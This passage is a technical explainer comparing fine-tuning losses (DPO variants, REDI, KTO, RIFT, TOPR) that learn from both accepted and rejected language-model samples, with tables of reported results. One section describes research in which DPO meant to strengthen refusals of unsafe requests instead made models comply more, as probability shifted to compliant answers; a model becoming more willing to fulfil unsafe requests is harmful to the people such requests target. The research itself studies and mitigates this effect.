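With rewards of 1 and 0, pairing the best sample with the worst also no longer picks out a single pair, because all the right answers tie and so do all the wrong ones. RS-DPO's rule at $\tau = 1$ would keep no pairs, since $\sigma(1)$ is only 0.73, which is below its threshold. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives $n(n-1)p(1-p)$ pairs on average. For 16 samples, that is 60 pairs at a pass rate of 0.5 but only about 22 at 0.1 or 0.9, so prompts of medium difficulty dominate the data unless the developer limits the pairs per prompt.

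With five samples per prompt, pairing the best sample with the worst gives the same pair as Xiao and colleagues' rule. The two methods differ only when a developer draws more samples, and the extra samples are then more useful for finding a better accepted sample than a worse rejected one.

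## How can one loss imitate accepted samples and still use rejected ones?

The DPO loss can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood drops faster. An imitation loss makes the accepted response more likely but does not use the rejected one. Several methods combine the two losses, usually on a fixed set of labeled samples.

To compare them, write the update from an accepted response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ as

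$$a\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;-\;b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Imitation has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO in this way, with weights $a = b = \beta w$. The factor $w = \sigma(-\beta[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)])$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as training separates the pair. The methods below change $a$, $b$ or both.

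### DPO with a likelihood term

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, added the supervised loss on the accepted response to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the accepted response. The accepted response's weight becomes $a = \beta w + \alpha/|y_w|$, while $b$ remains $\beta w$. With the paper's settings for GSM8K, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a 200-token solution starts with $a = 0.055$ and $b = 0.050$, so the extra term has little effect at first. Once $w$ falls to 0.05, $b$ is 0.005 and $a$ is 0.010, so half of the accepted response's weight comes from the imitation term.

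On GSM8K, the training loop worked as follows:

1. Sample 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems from the current model.
2. Split the solutions by whether the final answer is right, and add the dataset's human-written solution to the accepted group so that it is never empty.
3. Form 10 pairs per problem, reusing solutions if one group runs out, and skip problems with no wrong solution.
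4. Train the current model on the pairs, with a frozen copy of it as the reference policy.
5. Return to step 1 with the new model.

Pang and colleagues started from Llama-2-70B-Chat and ran four rounds on GSM8K and three each on the ARC science questions and MATH. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The rows for imitation and plain DPO are for a single round.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
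|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Imitating the accepted responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

The combined loss beat both of its parts on every dataset, though the gain from adding each part varied widely. Adding contrast to imitation gained 7.9 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC and 0.9 on MATH. Adding the likelihood term to DPO gained 11.3 points on GSM8K, 2.0 on ARC and 5.3 on MATH. Imitating the accepted responses before DPO did not work as a substitute for the likelihood term, and on GSM8K and MATH it left the model slightly worse than DPO alone.

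Pang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the log-probabilities of the training responses. On GSM8K, imitation raised the log-probabilities of rejected responses almost as much as those of accepted ones. Plain DPO lowered the log-probabilities of accepted responses as a side effect of lowering the probability of similar rejected responses. The combined loss raised the log-probabilities of accepted responses and lowered those of rejected ones. This fits the GSM8K results but does not explain the results on ARC and MATH. Plain DPO barely raised the accepted log-probabilities on either dataset, yet accuracy rose by 5 points on ARC and did not improve on MATH.

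Repeating the loop helped more than adding pairs. On GSM8K, doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave 74.8%, while running two rounds gave 78.0%. The gains then shrank to 3.1 points in the third round and 0.5 in the fourth. Wrong answers also became scarce as the model improved. The number of ARC pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000. On GSM8K, the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 for the last two rounds to try to get enough wrong answers. *LegalDrill* (2026) lists several later papers that also run DPO in rounds to improve reasoning.

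This evidence has two limits. Pang and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the combined loss but reported no separate search for plain DPO, which may have needed different settings. They also trained mostly on the model's own recent samples, and said it was unclear whether the likelihood term would be needed for responses from other models.

### Imitation first, then unequal weights

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, trained a small model on both the right and the wrong solutions of a stronger one. Their method, Reinforcement Distillation (REDI), uses a public collection of long mathematical solutions by reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The teacher attempted each problem until it got a correct solution, and its earlier failures served as rejected samples. In the first stage, the student, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, imitates about 78,000 correct solutions.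 In the second, it trains for one epoch on 53,000 pairs with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REDI}} = -\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|} + \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

The accepted response $y_w$ has weight $a = 1/|y_w|$, and the rejected response $y_l$ has weight $b = \alpha/|y_l|$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$, the loss only imitates the accepted response. At $\alpha = 1$, the average per-token log-probabilities of the two responses have equal weight. The loss needs no reference policy.

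Xu and colleagues arrived at the equal-weight version by letting $\beta$ approach zero in SimPO, a contrastive loss that compares average log-probabilities per token and requires a minimum margin between them. DPO has a similar limit. If $u$ is the gap $h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)$, then for small $\beta$

$$-\log\sigma(\beta u) \approx \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta u$$

A loss that is linear in $u$ gives every pair a constant weight, even a pair the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The loss also has no minimum, because lowering the probability of the rejected response always reduces it. Xu and colleagues prove that training converges, but the number of steps in their proof depends on the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and that difference is infinite here. In practice, training ends because it lasts only one epoch and the learning rate falls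 to zero.

The value of $\alpha$ affected stability. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the run with $\alpha = 1$ peaked at about 80.8% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and then collapsed. The run with $\alpha = 0.8$ learned about as quickly and did not collapse. The peak was lower with $\alpha = 0.5$, and accuracy stayed near its starting level with $\alpha = 0.2$. In the $\alpha = 0.8$ run, the log-probabilities of accepted and rejected solutions both fell steadily while accuracy rose. REDI's likelihood term therefore does not prevent the accepted log-probability from falling, and such a fall is not always a sign of failure.

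The next table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. Every method started from a model that had imitated the correct solutions for three epochs.

| Second stage | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9 |
| DPO | 47.2 |
| SimPO | 47.2 |
| REDI with $\alpha = 1$ | 47.7 |
| REDI with $\alpha = 0.8$ | 48.3 |

The standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points reflect only the randomness of sampling answers from a finished model, since each method appears to have been trained only once per setting. REDI's 1.1-point lead over DPO is about twice the standard error of the difference, while the 0.6-point difference from lowering $\alpha$ is small enough to be sampling noise. Xu and colleagues tried eleven settings for DPO, seven for REDI and only two for SimPO, and reported the best checkpoint of each. On pass@16, the average across the five benchmarks was 73.6% for DPO, 74.0% for REDI with $\alpha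 = 1$ and 73.5% for REDI with $\alpha = 0.8$, so REDI had no clear advantage when the model could make 16 attempts.

The best DPO run used $\beta = 0.001$, the smallest value tested. At that setting, a gap of 100 in log-probability lowers $w$ only from 0.50 to 0.475. This DPO baseline was therefore close to REDI with $\alpha = 1$, apart from the division by length, so it is unsurprising that they scored about the same. The comparison omits DPO with the likelihood term, the established method closest to REDI in purpose.

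The starting model could also have improved with more imitation. Training it for five epochs instead of three raised its average to 45.8%, so longer imitation alone could have provided 3.9 of the 6.4 points that REDI added. The five-epoch model is a better starting point for the test because accuracy levelled off at about that length of training. REDI raised that model's average to 49.5%, a gain of 3.7 points. The second stage repeats some accepted solutions, but the flat run with $\alpha = 0.2$ suggests that repetition at that learning rate did little.

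### KTO and prompts with only one kind of sample

A paired loss requires at least one accepted and one rejected response to the same prompt. For their RIFT experiments, Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B to sample eight answers to each of 3,000 MATH problems. Only 971 problems had both right and wrong answers. The others had eight right answers or eight wrong ones, so a method that pairs the model's samples with one another would discard them.

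Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each response has its own label and its own loss:

$$\ell_{\text{KTO}}(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta\,(h_\theta(y)-z_0))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is accepted}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta\,(z_0-h_\theta(y)))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is rejected}\end{cases}$$

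The reference point $z_0$ replaces the other response in a DPO pair. In theory, it is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Because computing this requires fresh samples, Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a small batch with a response to a different prompt, average $h_\theta$ over these pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They treat $z_0$ as a constant when computing the gradient, so it only determines where the loss levels off.

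Let $s = \sigma(\beta(h_\theta(y)-z_0))$. An accepted response has weight $a = \lambda_D\,\beta\,s(1-s)$, and a rejected one has $b = \lambda_U\,\beta\,s(1-s)$. Both weights are largest when $h_\theta(y) = z_0$ and approach zero as $h_\theta(y)$ moves away from $z_0$ in either direction. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose $h_\theta$ is 50 above or below $z_0$ has 3% of the maximum weight. DPO gives its largest weight to pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin, whereas KTO gives little weight to a response that is far on the wrong side of $z_0$. This helps if the label is a mistake, but as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, it can also cause the model to neglect examples that are correct but hard to learn.

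The coefficients $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of accepted and rejected responses, $n_D$ and $n_U$. The recommendation is to keep $\lambda_D n_D$ between 1 and 1.5 times $\lambda_U n_U$. Of the NuminaMath samples from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 65% were wrong, so with $\lambda_U = 1$ the rule gives a $\lambda_D$ between 1.8 and 2.8. A developer may want to give the rejected responses more weight when avoiding bad output, such as toxic text, matters more than producing good output.

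Ethayarajh and colleagues tested variants of the loss on a 7-billion-parameter chat model with UltraFeedback data. Scores are percentages. BBH stands for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Loss | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO without $z_0$ | 49.5 | 49.0 |
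| KTO with $\log\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$ | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of $\sigma$ | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The run with one response per prompt used half the data and contained no pairs, yet it beat DPO on both benchmarks. In another test, the researchers discarded 90% of the preferred responses, leaving one for every ten dispreferred ones. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on what remained still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data. The result was less clear on OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations. A Mistral model trained by KTO on one response per prompt won 63.1% of comparisons there, against 60.0% for DPO, with 90% confidence intervals extending almost 4 points each way.

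KTO can also work without a separate imitation stage. The 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO. DPO without supervised fine-tuning produced much longer responses that tended to ramble.

The researchers took the labels in these experiments from preference pairs, marking every preferred response as desirable and every dispreferred one as undesirable, an assumption they called naive. The experiments therefore show that KTO can learn without pairs, but they don't test it on failures that a checker identified. *MR-Align* (2025), which presents a method for making reasoning models more factual, builds on KTO and describes it as robust to unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable labels.

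### Why a negative reward needs a limit

The straight-line version of KTO, which fell to 6.1% on BBH, is close to the simplest way of using every sample. Give each response a reward $r$, positive if it is right and negative if it is wrong, and multiply its log-likelihood by it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{signed}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,r)}\big[\,r\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

A response with $r = 1$ adds $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to the loss, and this term can't fall below zero. But when $r = -0.2$, the term is $0.2\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which has no lower limit. It is −4.6 when the response has probability $10^{-10}$ and −46 at $10^{-100}$. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss by making a wrong answer less likely, long after the model has stopped producing it and regardless of how the probability of the right answers changes.

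Liu and colleagues prove this in the RIFT paper and describe it as a gradient explosion, because the derivative of the loss with respect to $\pi_\theta$ is proportional to $1/\pi_\theta$. But training changes the parameters, and the gradient of $\pi_\theta$ with respect to them is $\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The factors $1/\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_\theta$ cancel, leaving a weight of $b = |r|$, which doesn't explode but also doesn't shrink as the response becomes less likely.

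Signed rewards can work if something limits how far training lowers the probability of rejected samples. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested a version of PPO on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every dispreferred one. PPO clips the ratio between the new and old probability of each token, so the loss stops pushing down a rejected token's probability once it has fallen by a set fraction. This method matched DPO on the six models with up to 13 billion parameters but did worse on the seventh, which had 30 billion.

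### RIFT's bounded penalty

RIFT (reward-informed fine-tuning) limits the penalty by replacing $\log\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta$ for rejected samples only:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RIFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}\big[r\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}\big[r\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The substitution comes from the approximation $\log\pi \approx \pi - 1$, which is accurate only when $\pi$ is close to 1. Liu and colleagues chose it for its stability. With rewards of 1 for accepted responses and −0.2 for rejected ones, a rejected response contributes between 0 and 0.2 to the loss. Its weight is $b = 0.2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which approaches 0 as the response becomes unlikely.

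For a whole response, however, the rejected sample's weight is negligible even before training begins. If each of 300 tokens has probability 0.9, the response has probability $0.9^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{-14}$. The rejected sample then has a weight of about $4\times10^{-15}$, compared with 1 for an accepted sample. Taken literally, the formula is rejection-sampling fine-tuning plus a term too small to affect it.

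The loss would behave differently if it applied to each token. A token with probability 0.9 would have a weight of 0.18, and the penalty would be substantial. The paper defines the loss for whole responses, but its appendix discusses high- and low-probability tokens, so it is unclear which version produced the results. According to the appendix, the loss is meant to push hardest against the tokens the model is most sure of. Even the token version would not do this, because the derivative of a token's probability $p_t$ with respect to its own logit is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is 0.25 at $p_t = 0.5$ but only 0.01 at 0.99.

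Liu and colleagues also justify the loss as maximizing a lower bound on the expected reward. Their bound multiplies the loss by $1/c$, where $c$ is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives any sampled response. If $c$ is around $10^{-14}$, the bound is trillions of times lower than any reward the policy could receive, and raising it does not guarantee that the reward will rise.

The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

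| Model | Training problems | RFT | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 45.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NuminaMath | 39.0 | 41.6 | 42.9 |

RIFT came first in every row, but it differed from RFT in more than its use of rejected samples. RFT used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and RIFT used $2\times10^{-6}$, and the two ran in different software frameworks. The 11.4-point gain in the first row looks like the result of a poor RFT run, because the same model reached 35.9% with RFT on NuminaMath, where it had fewer accepted samples (11,235 instead of 15,941). In the other five rows, RIFT's advantage over RFT is between 1.8 and 3.9 points, which a better learning rate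 might explain.

On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model already trained for long reasoning, RFT also lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 37.9%, while RIFT raised it to 44.0%. Overly large updates could explain this too.

Changing the negative reward had almost no effect. Values of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 gave averages of 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.6 points over three runs. Liu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but one would also expect it if the rejected samples contributed nothing.

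The DPO baseline had a different problem because Liu and colleagues paired every sample with the dataset's reference solution, rather than pairing the model's right answers with its wrong ones. They marked the sample as preferred if it was right and the reference solution as preferred if the sample was wrong. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, two thirds of the pairs favored the sample and so trained the model to make a correct reference solution less likely. DFT, a form of imitation that weights each token by its probability and uses no rejected samples, scored 33.1% in that setting and beat this version of DPO.

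On the same model and data, KTO reached 35.8% and SimPO 30.5%. RIFT's 1.2-point lead over KTO is about as large as the variation between repeated RIFT runs. RIFT used less memory, peaking at 20.1 GB compared with 42.9 GB for KTO and 43.3 GB for DPO, because it needs no reference policy. When the samples are fixed, a developer can save much of this memory in DPO by computing the reference log-probabilities once before training.

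### How much of the improvement comes from contrast?

The losses differ most in how they treat a rejected response that has already become unlikely. The table shows $b/a$, the push on the rejected response as a fraction of the push on the accepted one. Each response has 300 tokens, and each token starts with probability 0.9. In the last column, the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 50 and the accepted response's is unchanged. The settings are $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO and KTO, $\alpha = 1$ for the likelihood term, $\alpha = 0.8$ for REDI, equal KTO coefficients with $z_0 = 0$, and rewards of 1 and −0.2.

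| Loss | $b/a$ at the start | $b/a$ after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| REDI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| KTO | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Signed rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| RIFT on whole responses | almost 0 | almost 0 |

KTO and DPO with the likelihood term start as contrastive losses and turn into imitation as the rejected response becomes unlikely. In plain DPO, the weights on the accepted and rejected responses shrink together, so training on the pair nearly stops. REDI and signed rewards keep pushing down the probability of rejected responses at the same rate, so they depend more on a small learning rate and early stopping.

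The experiments support adding contrast to imitation more firmly than they support any one of these losses. The most direct evidence comes from Pang and colleagues, who used the same accepted responses for imitation and the combined loss. The combined loss did better on all three datasets, though barely on MATH. Xu and colleagues' gain of 3.7 points after imitation had levelled off supports the same conclusion for a teacher's samples. RIFT's results add little evidence until someone repeats them with equal learning rates.

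Plain DPO is a poor baseline for the newer losses because these papers either reported no tuning for it, used a $\beta$ so small that it almost became REDI, or trained it on pairs that penalized correct solutions. A simpler check would be to run each new loss with the weight on rejected samples set to zero and everything else unchanged. Xu and colleagues tested no $\alpha$ below 0.2, and Liu and colleagues tested no negative reward closer to zero than −0.2, so neither group measured what its loss achieves without rejected samples.

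## Why can pushing down rejected samples damage a model?

Lowering the probability of a rejected response raises the probability of others, and the penalty does not control which ones. The model improves if its other likely responses are good, but it can get worse if they are bad, or if training keeps lowering the rejected response's probability long after the model has stopped producing it.

### A falling loss can hide a failing response

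DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, and that training lowers the log-probability of the accepted response by 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and that of the rejected response by 25. The loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times[-10-(-25)]\big) = -\log\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.20$$

This loss is well below the starting value of 0.69, but the accepted response is now $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely. The loss would be the same if the accepted response had gained 5 nats and the rejected one had lost 10.

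*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. The paper calls this benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Benign cases may be common, because an open question has many good answers and the dataset contains only one or two of them. In the REDI experiments, for example, the log-probabilities of accepted solutions fell steadily while accuracy rose.

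### Where the lost probability goes

Razin and colleagues looked for the simplest case in which displacement does harm. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with it in a single token. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens for one epoch, then trained it with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

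| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens of a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred one, such as lowercase "yes", but when they had similar meanings, much of it often went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

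The explanation lies in the last step of the network. The model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and every token in the vocabulary has an output vector $W$. A token's logit is the dot product of the two. To widen the margin between "No" and "Never", DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$, which changes the logit of any token $z$ in proportion to

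$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}\rangle$$

Suppose each output vector has two numbers, the first of which measures agreement. The vectors are $(-2, 1)$ for "No", $(-3, 0)$ for "Never" and $(2, 1)$ for "Yes". The update moves the hidden vector along the difference between "No" and "Never", which is $(1, 1)$, so the logits change in proportion to −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains more than either. Subtracting the vectors removes most of what the two denials share and leaves the fact that "Never" is the stronger denial, so moving away from it means moving towards agreement. The update also changes the output vectors of "No" and "Never", which helps "No", so displacement occurs only when the effect on the hidden vector is stronger.

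For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden vectors at every token position in the preferred and dispreferred responses:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score means the two responses look more alike to the model, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. To test this, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each subset. The order of the scores matched the order of the falls exactly. With the lowest-scoring pairs, the preferred responses became more likely. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor the similarity of their final hidden vectors predicted the falls.

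The score also depends on length. Over 99% of the dot products between hidden vectors were positive for Llama-3-8B on this dataset, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms and raises the score even if its content is quite different.

### Training for refusals that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to strengthen the refusals of Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both responses had the same label, a reward model determined which was better.

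DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal in favour of another. As with "No" and "Never", probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the request.

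Razin and colleagues remedied this by filtering the data. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more. The filter mostly removed pairs whose two responses were of the same type. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred response also prevented the drop, but the filter raised the refusal rate more. The experiment didn't measure helpfulness, so a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly.

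These results complicate the case for near-miss pairs, because similar pairs are also the most likely to lower the accepted response's probability. The number of edits between the two responses did not predict this drop, so a developer would have to compute similarity from the model's hidden vectors, which takes one pass over the dataset.

### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also follow from the arithmetic of probabilities, without any similarity between responses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed what happens when an update pushes down a single token. A step of size $k$ against token $y$ changes the logits as follows:

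$$\Delta z_y = -k\,[1-\pi(y)], \qquad \Delta z_i = +k\,\pi(i) \quad\text{for every other token } i$$

The logit of every other token rises in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. The table shows the probabilities of four tokens after a step with $k = 1$, a large step chosen to make the effect visible.

| Token pushed down | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
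| None | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| W | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| X | 0.877 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.006 |
| Z | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |

Pushing down the most likely token, W, makes all the others more likely. Pushing down Z, which already had a probability of only 0.01, raises W's probability by 0.103 but lowers Z's by 0.008. The other 92% of W's gain comes from X and Y, which the update did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. As in the four-answer example, it does harm when the policy's most likely answer is wrong.

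Accepted samples can cancel the effect. If each response to a prompt has its own logit and carries a signed weight $w_y$ in the loss, positive for accepted samples and negative for rejected ones, a gradient step changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y = \eta\,\big[w_y - S\,\pi(y)\big], \qquad S = \sum_y w_y$$

When the rejected samples have more total weight, $S$ is negative and every logit gets a boost proportional to its current probability. The boost is zero when the weights balance. It becomes negative when the accepted samples have more weight, which lowers the logit of the most likely response the most.

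A DPO pair weights its two responses equally, so the positive and negative effects cancel while the responses share opening tokens. After they diverge, the later tokens of the rejected response follow text that the accepted response does not contain, so only the negative part acts there. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation and expect squeezing to dominate when the two contexts are dissimilar.

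Ren and Sutherland tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 preference pairs at a time. During DPO, the log-probabilities of the preferred responses, the dispreferred ones and rephrasings of both all eventually fell. The missing probability had gone to the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred response. The summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the other responses fall faster, as the formula implies, because it concentrates the policy on fewer tokens. They suggest that the same concentration may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after preference training.

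Their remedy is to fine-tune on the rejected responses as well as the accepted ones before running DPO. The rejected responses are then likely when DPO starts to push them down, so the update takes most of the probability from them and less from other responses. They tested this on Qwen1.5-1.8B with HH-RLHF data. Before DPO, the modified model won only 47% of comparisons with a model trained in the usual way. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to GPT-3.5 and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. After two epochs, Claude preferred it only 52% of the time, which is within sampling error of an even split.

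In models that handle images and text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes the same effect to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already gives a low probability. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but often still enough to cause squeezing.

### Rejected samples from an older policy

Sampling from the current policy limits the damage automatically. If the probability of a wrong answer falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, training pushes it down only one hundredth as often, because it appears that much less in new samples. A fixed batch still contains the answer, so training on that batch keeps pushing it down as often as before.

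A penalty pushes a token's logit down harder as the token becomes less likely. An update changes a token's own logit in proportion to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. Imitation therefore slows down as it succeeds, with the factor falling from 0.5 at $\pi = 0.5$ to 0.1 at $\pi = 0.9$. But when a penalty lowers $\pi$ from 0.9 to 0.01, the factor grows from 0.1 to 0.99.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, proposed a correction, known as TOPR, that treats accepted and rejected samples differently. If $\mu$ is the policy that generated the samples, the average update is

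$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\,c(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big], \qquad c(y) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } r(y)\ge 0\\[2pt] \min\!\left(\dfrac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},\,1\right) & \text{if } r(y)<0\end{cases}$$

The table compares the factor $c$ with that of other methods for a response that has become 100 times less likely since sampling, and for one that has become 100 times more likely.

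| Method | Accepted, less likely | Accepted, more likely | Rejected, less likely | Rejected, more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of accepted samples | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed rewards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance weights | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Truncated importance weights | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

TOPR keeps full weight on accepted samples so that the model can recover a good answer that has become unlikely, but it reduces the weight on rejected samples as they become less likely. RIFT's bounded loss also shrinks the penalty with the response's probability, but for a long response that probability is tiny from the start. TOPR divides the probability by $\mu$, so its factor starts at 1, though it can then fall quickly. If each of 300 tokens becomes 2% less likely, the factor drops to 0.002.

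The squeezing also ends as the factor on rejected samples shrinks. With rewards of 1 and −1 and 80% of samples wrong, the total weight $S$ starts at $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ and turns positive once the average factor falls below 0.25. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the TOPR objective has an upper bound, and that it would have none if the factor had any minimum above zero.

They trained Llama 3 8B on 16 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, in one pass over the data and without a KL penalty. Training with signed rewards worked well at first but then collapsed, and by the end most outputs were degenerate. PPO made little progress because clipping soon stopped most of its updates. DPO did better, but still clearly worse than TOPR. Training on the right answers alone was stable but substantially less accurate than TOPR.

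Some of that gain came from better formatting. An output without the phrase "The answer is" counted as invalid, and TOPR was the only one of the four methods to reduce invalid outputs substantially. Le Roux and colleagues also trained a model to judge whether solutions were right. The share of judgements that their program could not read fell from 34.2% to 0.9%, while accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%. If those accuracy figures count unreadable judgements as wrong, accuracy on the readable ones rose from about 50% to 72%, which would mean the model learned more than the format.

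The exact form of the weights mattered less than expected from the theory. Ordinary importance weights performed as well as TOPR in the default setting, where gradient clipping limited the size of each update. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened the clipping and used a dataset with 60% wrong answers, TOPR still improved on the starting model, but training with ordinary weights raised the share of bad reasoning from 12% to 31%.

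### Lowering the baseline

Arnal and colleagues proposed a simpler remedy in 2025, asymmetric REINFORCE. It needs no probabilities from the old policy. As *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes it, the method subtracts slightly less than the group's average reward $\bar r$, so each sample has the weight $r - \bar r + \delta$. With rewards of 1 and 0, a pass rate of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.1$, accepted samples have a weight of 0.6 and rejected ones −0.4, instead of 0.5 and −0.5. The average update splits into two parts:

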